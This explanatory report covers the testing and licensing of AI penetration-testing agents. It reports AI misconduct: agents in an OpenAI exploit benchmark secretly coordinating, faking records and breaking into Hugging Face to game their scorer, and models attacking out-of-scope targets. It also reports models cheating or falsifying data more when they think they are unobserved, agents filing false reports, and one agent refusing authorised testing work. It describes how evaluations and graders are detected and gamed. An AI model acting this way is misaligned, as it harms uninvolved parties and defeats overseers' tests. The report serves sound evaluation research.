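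The authority could instead require a full exam only after a material change, meaning one that could plausibly affect competence or safety. At least one scheme for autonomous penetration testers already has such a rule. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. A new model or access to administrator passwords is clearly material, while a correction to the layout of the agent's reports probably isn't. Extra training is harder to judge, because training on the 6,000 examples of insecure code looked like a narrow change but had broad effects. A cautious rule would treat any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions as material unless a short automated retest showed no difference. That retest would still find only fairly large or frequent changes in behaviour.

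The exam itself may also need an expiry date. AI models have beaten some cyber ranges within months of first attempting them. Once nearly every new agent passes a range, retesting agents on it would only confirm that it had become too easy.

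## Do AI agents' test results predict their work on live systems?

Test results only partly predict how AI agents will perform on live systems. Agents that do well on security tests can also find and exploit familiar kinds of flaws on real networks. But test scores have been a poor guide to which agent will do best there, and most tests don't measure false reports, damage, or whether the agent stays within its authorized scope.

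### The cyber ranges of 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests new AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training or testing attackers and defenders. It began with public capture-the-flag challenges, small exercises in which the solver proves a break-in by retrieving hidden text called a flag. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such challenges lack realism and complexity and poorly represent the monitoring defenders do.

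AI models soon began completing AISI's own ranges. The first was The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

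AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI planted no weaknesses in it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models built or repaired their own tools along the way, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

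The conditions were easier than those of a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it did not test the models as the public can use them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters less for a penetration tester than for a criminal, because the customer has agreed to the attack. The safeguards are a bigger concern, since an agent with them switched on might refuse part of the job.

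The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the two Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to gentic.news, by February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capability from 8 months to 4.7. At that rate, capability would roughly double in the time it took to build the range.

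Evaluators can still use a range that models always beat to compare them by time and cost. For example, GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long as its successor. But Zero Energy would soon be too easy as a pass-or-fail exam.

### Fresh flaws and real products

Examiners can keep a test hard by replacing its tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, but only 39 percent on a version with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, much as a candidate might study leaked answers, or the newer flaws may be harder. Testing a model whose training ended before either set became public would help to settle this, because it could not have memorised the flaws in either.

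FrontierCyber, a test from the security company Irregular, uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rates were 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges.

The same model therefore did better on both FrontierCyber and Zero Energy. But a model that beat AISI's hardest range on every completed run still failed most of the medium and hard challenges on real products. It also did better on the hard challenges than the medium ones, so an examiner can't assume that an agent that can do a hard task can do all the easier ones.

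### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared ten professionals with six existing agents and a new agent, ARTEMIS. They looked for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines while it was in everyday use. The professionals received $2,000 each and were asked to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

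In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a to-do list and assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight of which worked at once. Another component tries to reproduce each weakness before ARTEMIS reports it. Lin and colleagues ran one version that used only GPT-5 and another that mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Entrants earned points for each valid weakness based on how hard it was to find and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for how serious it was. For example, logging in to a server's management system with the factory password earned 3 points for finding the weakness, 3 for exploiting it and 8 because it was critical, or 14 in all.

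| Rank | Entrant | Reports | Valid | Score | Certificates held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 8, including OSCP |
| 2 | ARTEMIS (mixed models) | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | 5 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 85.8 | 7 |
| 5 | Professional 5 | 7 | 100% | 68.4 | 3, including OSCP |
| 6 | Professional 3 | 7 | 100% | 65.0 | OSCP only |
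| 7 | ARTEMIS (GPT-5) | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | |
| 8 | Professional 8 | 4 | 100% | 53.0 | 1 |
| 9 | Professional 9 | 6 | 83% | 48.0 | 2 |
| 10 | Professional 10 | 6 | 100% | 39.0 | 1 |
| 11 | Codex (GPT-5) | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | |
| 12 | Professional 6 | 4 | 75% | 26.4 | OSCP only |
| 13 | Professional 7 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 2, including OSCP |
| 14 | CyAgent (Claude Sonnet 4) | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | |
| 15 | CyAgent (GPT-5) | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | |

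Three more agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while surveying the network. The models in the study date from 2025 and current ones would probably rank higher, so the study is now more useful for what it shows about tests than for its ranking of agents against people.

Scores on Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag challenges, would not have predicted how these agents ranked on the university's live network. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of the challenges and CyAgent with GPT-5 solved 45.9 percent, but on the network they scored 53.2 and 19.4. CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 35 percent on Cybench, yet it slightly outscored CyAgent with GPT-5 on the network. With one result per agent, the small difference between the two CyAgent versions may be luck, but the 34-point gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent with GPT-5 is probably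 too large to be.

Differences in how long agents keep working may explain much of the gap. A Cybench challenge involves a single machine, so an agent doesn't need to plan for long. On the university network, CyAgent stopped after just under two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept working because it could summarise its progress and start a new session.

The software around the model also determined whether it would do the work at all. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the work inside Claude Code but carried out attacks inside ARTEMIS. An authority that had tested it only in Claude Code might have concluded that it was unwilling to hack. This is another reason to license a configuration instead of a model.

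### False reports and the price of an agent

Of the 71 reports the professionals submitted, 69 were valid, compared with only 27 of the 41 submitted by the five agents in the table. At least one of the agents' invalid reports was a duplicate, but most described something that was not a real weakness. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS once reported a successful login with a default password after the server returned "200 OK". The server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have noticed.

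The scoring gave no points for invalid reports but didn't deduct any either. If it had deducted five points for each, the better version of ARTEMIS would have fallen from second place to fourth. False reports take up customers' staff time, so an exam that doesn't penalise them favours agents that report everything they suspect.

Lin and colleagues' best-known cost comparison, $18 an hour for an agent and $60 an hour for a professional, uses the version of ARTEMIS that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the cost of the people who watched the agents or checked their reports.

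ARTEMIS missed some weaknesses because it could not use graphical programs. Eight of the ten professionals took control of Windows machines through a remote-access web page that required no password. ARTEMIS looked up flaws in the remote-access product online, reported some minor ones and moved on. But working only with text commands also helped it break into an old server. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load its page, and people had given up on it.

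Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so it seems to have had the technical skill but failed to recognise where to use it. An exam that points out the target mostly tests technical skill.

### Did the professionals' certificates predict their rank?

Lin and colleagues did not set out to test this, but they list the certificates each professional reported. The five who held the OSCP came first, fourth, fifth, ninth and tenth among the ten professionals. Their average score was 59, compared with 63 for the five without it.

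This is not evidence that the OSCP is useless. The other five all held a different certificate in offensive security, so the study had no uncertified group for comparison. The university network had few Windows machines, so the OSCP's large Active Directory component was of little use there. With only ten people, the study could easily have measured a correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8 even if the true one were 0.33, the usual figure for work-sample tests.

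The number of certificates each professional held predicted rank better, with a rank correlation of about 0.73. The top four held between three and eight each, and the other six held one or two. People who collect certificates may have longer careers or more interest in the work, so the extra exams may not have made them better. The winner had also done a good deal of reconnaissance before the official start.

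OffSec forbids AI chatbots in the OSCP exam, so an agent can't currently take it on the same terms as these professionals. Testing an agent on practice machines of similar difficulty would give a partial comparison, but OffSec wouldn't mark the agent's report, and that marking ought to expose false claims.

### One marked target or a whole domain

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* shows how much it helps an agent in a test to be told where to look. The researchers built ten websites with weaknesses modelled on real break-ins and hid a flag in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same nine. Six of these cost less than $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10.

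The researchers then gave the agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges and asked them to find weaknesses anywhere in it. The weaknesses were the same, but the agents no longer found all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between websites and tested superficial problems, while a human tester narrowed the search when something looked promising.

Even with a marked target, the agents solved three of the nine challenges in only 30 to 60 percent of runs. Wiz Research and Irregular count these as solved because an attacker can try again cheaply and needs to succeed only once. At a 30 percent success rate, five independent runs would find the flaw about 83 percent of the time. But a single run would miss it 70 percent of the time, and a customer who paid for only one might take the clean report as proof that the website was safe. An operator could run the agent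 five times, but each run on a live system adds traffic and more false reports to check.

The agents sometimes failed for surprisingly simple reasons. One challenge required finding a folder named "uploads" that was open to the internet. The agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try instead of using standard search tools, and they failed if their list lacked "uploads". In the one challenge that no agent solved, the password was in public code on GitHub, and the agents never looked there.

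An agent also learns from a flag that a weakness exists and when it has successfully exploited it. Without flags, the researchers saw more false reports and more exaggerated claims. False reports are a bigger problem on real networks because most machines have no serious flaw. Suppose 80 of 8,000 machines have one, and an agent detects 90 percent of those 80 but wrongly reports 1 percent of the sound machines. It would produce 72 true reports and about 79 false ones. The same agent would make no false reports of this kind in an exam where every machine was vulnerable.

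Wiz Research and Irregular also tried an agent on a real incident, in which an attacker had used stolen cloud credentials. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A person then searched with a much longer list of possible web addresses and in about five minutes found a management page that still accepted its default password. The comparison was not quite fair, because the agent had started with three addresses from an earlier search and kept investigating those, and the person had watched it fail. But customers also give testers incomplete or misleading information, and a good tester has to question it.

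### Agents on AISI's own systems

The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks of attacks by AI agents on a staging version of the institute's own research platform, a separate copy with the same defences but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see.

AI models found serious flaws that AISI had not known about. One model linked five steps into an attack that reached other users' data, for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI compares the skills involved to those it tests in its ranges, so this is some of the better evidence that success on a range carries over to systems people use.

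The agents were much worse at judging how much a flaw mattered. When AISI had a model review the platform's source code, this method produced the most reports rated high or critical, but many of the problems were less serious than the model suggested or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises by AISI's engineers. The method was the easiest to start, but it took the most human time because only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports.

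The exercise also suggests that a range without defenders doesn't test how easily an agent can be detected. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected its repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. An agent that succeeds quickly on a range without defenders may be too noisy to test whether a customer could detect a careful attacker.

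### A medical exam without the patient

A medical study gives reason for caution about tests that leave out the people who will use an AI system. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues tested three AI models, including GPT-4o, on ten medical scenarios they had written. Given the full description without a human user involved, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP, in 56.3 percent.

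The researchers then asked 1,298 members of the British public to deal with the same scenarios. Some used one of the models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Participants with a model did no better than the control group. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent.

The models still had their medical knowledge, but problems in the conversation made it harder for participants to benefit from it. Participants often left out important symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered, and they sometimes failed to act on a correct suggestion. A doctor would have asked more questions, which is why an OSCE uses a role player instead of a written summary. Tests that used another AI model as the patient did not predict the problem either.

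Newer models may be better at asking questions, but a penetration testing agent depends on people in much the same way. A customer may forget to mention that one server controls hospital equipment, or may read a long report and fix the wrong weakness first. A test range where the agent receives perfect instructions and only has to retrieve a flag would not reveal either problem.

### Damage, scope and business context

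Finding and exploiting familiar kinds of flaw is the skill most likely to carry over from tests to live systems. On the university network, agents found default passwords, shared folders open to anyone and badly outdated software, much as they do in exercises. There is far less evidence on whether they would work safely if nobody were watching.

Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the agreed scope or do anything unsafe. This is encouraging, because the network was real and the agents could have done harm. But a researcher watched every session and could end it at any moment. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved some actions that its defences would normally have blocked. The result therefore covers only a small number of closely supervised runs.

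Other evidence about scope is mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope, but customers can't tell from that comparison how often Astra strays. The AI Security Institute has found that agents under test took unsanctioned actions on the real internet, and one of the agents in the Wiz and Irregular study took a flag from a database outside its challenge.

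An exam could measure more of this without using a real customer's systems. Examiners could include many machines with no flaw and deduct points for false reports. They could simulate staff using the network and record every interruption. To test judgement about the business, they could describe what each system is for, include a few deliberate compromises, and ask the agent which three weaknesses the company should fix first.

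## Do AI agents behave differently when they are being tested?

Some AI agents behave better when they can tell that a task is a test, while others hardly change. An agent that has learned to chase high scores may behave worse in a test than at work. Either difference could lead a licensing authority to misjudge how the agent will treat a customer's network.

### How a score can overstate conduct

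An agent may have seen the exam's tasks in training, because developers train models on vast amounts of text that can include published security challenges and their solutions. A person who has studied leaked exam answers knows it and can admit it, but a model may be unable to report where it learned something, and its developer may not have checked. Training on exam tasks mostly inflates scores for skill, but it can also inflate scores for conduct. For example, an agent trained on one kind of scope trap may avoid that trap and fall for others.

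An agent may also pursue the score instead of the task. The missile officers who shared answers did so because perfect scores helped their careers. An agent's training may similarly have rewarded whatever scored well, including shortcuts, and the agent could keep taking shortcuts at work wherever it expects someone to grade the result.

Finally, an agent may be able to tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and it may or may not then behave differently. People change their behaviour in tests too, which is why the supermarket cashiers' timed speeds were a poor guide to their speeds on ordinary shifts. But people tire of being careful, while an agent could stay careful through every test, however long. Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse than it is, if it takes risks on a simulated network that it would avoid on a real one.

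Developers can raise scores as well. Fortune (2026) describes a known industry practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get the best result. Even under the same conditions, repeated runs would raise the best score by chance. If an agent's score varied by about 3 points from run to run, the best of five runs would be about 3.5 points above its average.

### Asking models to spot a test

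The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a record of a conversation or task and ask whether it came from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested nine leading models this way, using 1,000 records from 61 sources. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents using tools.

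*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 new records. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because the records and questions were different.

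Li and colleagues also found two flaws in earlier methods. First, models judge partly by writing style. When six models rated how test-like records of real use were, all six rated the work of Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model had produced a record explained about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings. Second, a question that works well for one model may work badly for another. Using the same questions for every model lowered some AUROC figures by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model separately.

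Even with an AUROC of 0.89, an agent could not reliably pick out tests hidden among ordinary jobs. Suppose the agent rates how likely each job is to be a test, and its ratings of tests and real jobs follow bell curves of equal width. If it treats a job as a test only when the rating is higher than for 95 percent of real jobs, it would recognise about 54 percent of the tests. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs were tests, it would recognise about 5 of them and mistake about 50 real jobs for tests. An agent that was careful only when it suspected a test would therefore be careful on those 50 real jobs and still miss nearly half of the tests.

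Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably gives an upper limit on how often it recognises tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues did not check. The method also doesn't show what a model does once it has recognised a test.

### Reading a model's reasoning

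Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search it for remarks about being tested. Such remarks have already made some results hard to use. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the extreme scenarios, such as an opportunity for blackmail, were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Remarks by AI models about being tested have become more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent.

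In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for the work.

A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. If an agent recognises a share *a* of tests and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate *c* in the rest, the examiner will observe a rate of

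(1 − a) × c

If Astra recognised half of the tests, the examiner would see only half of its true rate. The observed 0.17 percent would then mean a true rate of 0.34 percent, which is still far below Sol's. For awareness to explain the whole difference between the two models, Astra would have had to recognise about 99.5 percent of the tests. Its written reasoning mentioned being tested much less often than that, but may not show every time it was aware of a test.

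Researchers can look for unspoken awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports that Anthropic found clear signs of this awareness in 7.6 percent of conversation turns in an automated audit, either in the internal activity or in what the model wrote. The model voiced its awareness in only 1.1 percent of turns, so reading its words alone would have missed about six out of seven cases.

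According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic counted only the audit conversations in which internal signs of awareness of being tested seemed to affect a concrete choice by the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. These made up 43 percent of its audit conversations, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An examiner would need to know both to correct a score.

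### Changing the cues

The most direct way to find out is to run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, and compare what the agent does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison for a task that offers the agent a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but the rate fell to 7 percent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 percent.

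The comparison covers a single task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. Still, an authority that announced its exam would have measured a cheating rate of 7 percent, when the rate without the announcement was nearly five times as high. It could not have used the figures for Fable 5.1 to correct the result, even though the same company made both models.

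Other changes in wording can have large effects. AISI gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. An exam with clear instructions would therefore miss most of this behaviour, and a customer might well forget to mention the internet.

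It is unclear how far awareness of being tested explains these attacks. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think the targets were fake, the results would be weaker evidence that it is dangerous on real networks. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

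### Teaching a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developer wants, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

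Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had learned the grader preferred, the model was following the grader rather than the users.

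If the researchers had stated the grader's preferences in the instructions, a capable model might have recognised this as a test and picked the answer that looked best. They checked their method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions tended to side more with the grader. The results changed little when the conflict was between two other parties, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

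In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

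The late version of the model already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore hardly changed its behaviour, but documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest. An examiner known to reward honesty would have seen a mostly honest model, so the exam result would have depended on the model's beliefs about the examiner.

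Højmark and colleagues also compared an ordinary version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with one trained to cheat on coding tests. On average, the ordinary version shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. This suggests that rewarding one kind of cheating can make a model more responsive to graders in general.

The o3 versions were not finished products, and the results apply mainly to coding, where developers use reinforcement learning heavily. But penetration testing is similar to coding, and an automated grader can easily score a captured flag. Training agents on exam-style networks where only flags counted could therefore produce agents that pursue flags with little regard for anything else.

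### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit known software flaws to capture flags. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published their findings in August.

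Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards switched off.

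Many of the agents could not solve their tasks as instructed. ExploitGym tells each agent to use one particular flaw, but its creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they thought the scoring system would read their records and reject those flags.

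The agents therefore hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scoring system worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that this, more than stealing answers, was the agents' main motive. It was a mistake, because OpenAI was not using a scorer that read their records. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The exercise had failed as an exam even before the break-in. It included tasks that nobody could solve as instructed, did not keep candidates apart, and would have accepted answers obtained by cheating. A perfect score would not have been evidence that an agent could exploit the intended flaws. At least 7 percent of the records the investigators examined also contained false entries that agents had made while testing ways to deceive the scorer, so the evidence for marking was not entirely reliable either.

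These faults do not excuse the agents' conduct. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended flaw, and Hugging Face had not agreed to any test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents understood that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined it because it might help them and the other agents cheat. A human candidate who broke into another company's computers to learn how an exam was marked would fail it and probably be prosecuted. The agents knew they were being tested, which in this case made their behaviour worse because it gave them a score to try to raise.

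Højmark's results suggest how such a motive could develop, but Wijk and colleagues did not study the agents' training. They also could not question the research model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the material. They caught it making several errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed any important removals.

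Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its August 2026 risk report, the company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### When awareness changes little

A model can recognise tests well without behaving very differently in them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the company had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects". Similarly, Fable 5.1 cheated at nearly the same rate with and without the benchmark line. This consistency was hardly reassuring, because the model cheated in more than half of the runs either way.

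More realistic tests can also reduce awareness of being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier coding agents and had Astra and Sol redo the last step of each with simulated tools. When another model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time. A perfect imitation would have been chosen 50 percent of the time. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests but more than the 0.76 percent in the original records.

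Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in the simulation, such as deleting data without approval, while Sol received 73. OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra's improvement was not just a result of behaving better when it knew it was being tested, although the exclusion would not remove tasks in which a model was aware but didn't say so.

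The improvement was larger in tests that resembled the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave both models very hard ExploitGym tasks and planted an extra flag on a system the models had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. In simulated office work, which tested for mistakes such as unauthorised purchases, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8 percent for Sol to 3.4 percent for Astra.

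Astra may have recognised the planted flag as a trap, or learned from training on similar situations. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. Another possible explanation is that office work offers more ways to go wrong by accident. The results don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that an authority should not rely on a single well-known trap.

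### What examiners can do

Examiners can guard against agents that have trained on the exam by keeping the tasks private or, as OpenAI did, by using flaws less than three months old. If a rented model runs on its developer's servers, the examiner has to send the tasks there, so a contract should forbid the developer to keep them or train on them. An agent with internet access may also find answers during the exam. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports that, on a benchmark of 1,266 problems, the model came across leaked answers to nine. In two other cases, it guessed that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and found the answers. Even when the tasks are private, an agent may recognise that it is in some kind of exam.

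Isolated scoring means keeping the scoring system, the answers and the official records where the agent can't reach them. Each agent should also have its own copy of the network and share no resources with other agents. The examiner should check beforehand that every task has a permitted solution, unless the task is meant to test how the agent reacts when there isn't one. In that case, an agent that honestly reports failure should earn full marks.

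Isolation protects the score, but it doesn't make an agent less inclined to cheat. An agent could try to reach the scoring system, fail, and still get a good mark for its other work, which would hide the problem. Examiners should therefore record such attempts and count them against the agent. An agent might still guess what earns marks and do only that, which is another reason to score damage, false reports and respect for scope as well as flags.

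In a blinded run, the agent gets no sign that it is being tested. An examiner could run the same tasks with and without announcing the test, as peralice did, and treat a large difference in behaviour as a reason to refuse a licence. Occasional checks hidden among real jobs would also be blinded, like the road measurements that exposed Volkswagen's cars. At least one scheme for certifying autonomous penetration testers has a clause on blinded runs.

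Even if nobody tells an agent that it is being tested, a network with no staff, no ordinary traffic and an obvious flag still looks like an exam. Examiners could measure how convincing their network is by asking several models, including the one the agent runs on, to distinguish records of the test from records of real jobs. If the models nearly always succeed, the run is not effectively blinded. If they do little better than chance, awareness of the test is less likely to have distorted the result, provided the models answered honestly.

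An agent that fails a hidden check on a live system may do real damage. The customer should own everything the agent could reach during the check, and a person should be ready to stop the agent.

Some agents will mistake real systems for simulated ones, however realistic the exam is. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. An examiner should therefore fail an agent that attacks a forbidden machine, even if its reasoning shows that it thought the machine was fake.

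## How many trials would show that an agent rarely causes serious harm?

An examiner would need nearly 30,000 trials with no serious harm to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs. The trials would also have to be independent and resemble real jobs, and exams seldom meet both conditions.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of a serious failure in every trial, such as crashing a hospital's booking system, and no trial affects another. The probability that it completes n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

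p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a serious failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

After ten clean trials, an agent could still be causing serious harm in a quarter of its jobs. In the study on the university network, none of the five agents that reported weaknesses left the agreed scope. Even if those had been five independent trials of one agent, the upper limit on how often it would leave the scope would be 45 percent.

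The requirement is also hard for fairly safe agents to meet. An agent that fails exactly once in 10,000 jobs has only a 5 percent chance of completing 29,956 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it could fail no more than about once in 284,000 jobs. An examiner could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,400 trials to support the same claim.

### A million jobs

An agent that fails seriously once in 10,000 jobs will have about 100 serious failures in a million jobs. A human penetration tester who does 40 jobs a year for 25 years does 1,000 jobs, and at the same rate would have about a 10 percent chance of ever failing seriously.

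A thousand such testers would together cause as many failures as the agent, but those failures would be spread across about 95 people and several decades, and would probably happen for different reasons. An authority that licenses one careless tester by mistake puts at most a thousand jobs at risk and can withdraw that licence without affecting anyone else's, whereas a mistake about the agent puts all million jobs at risk.

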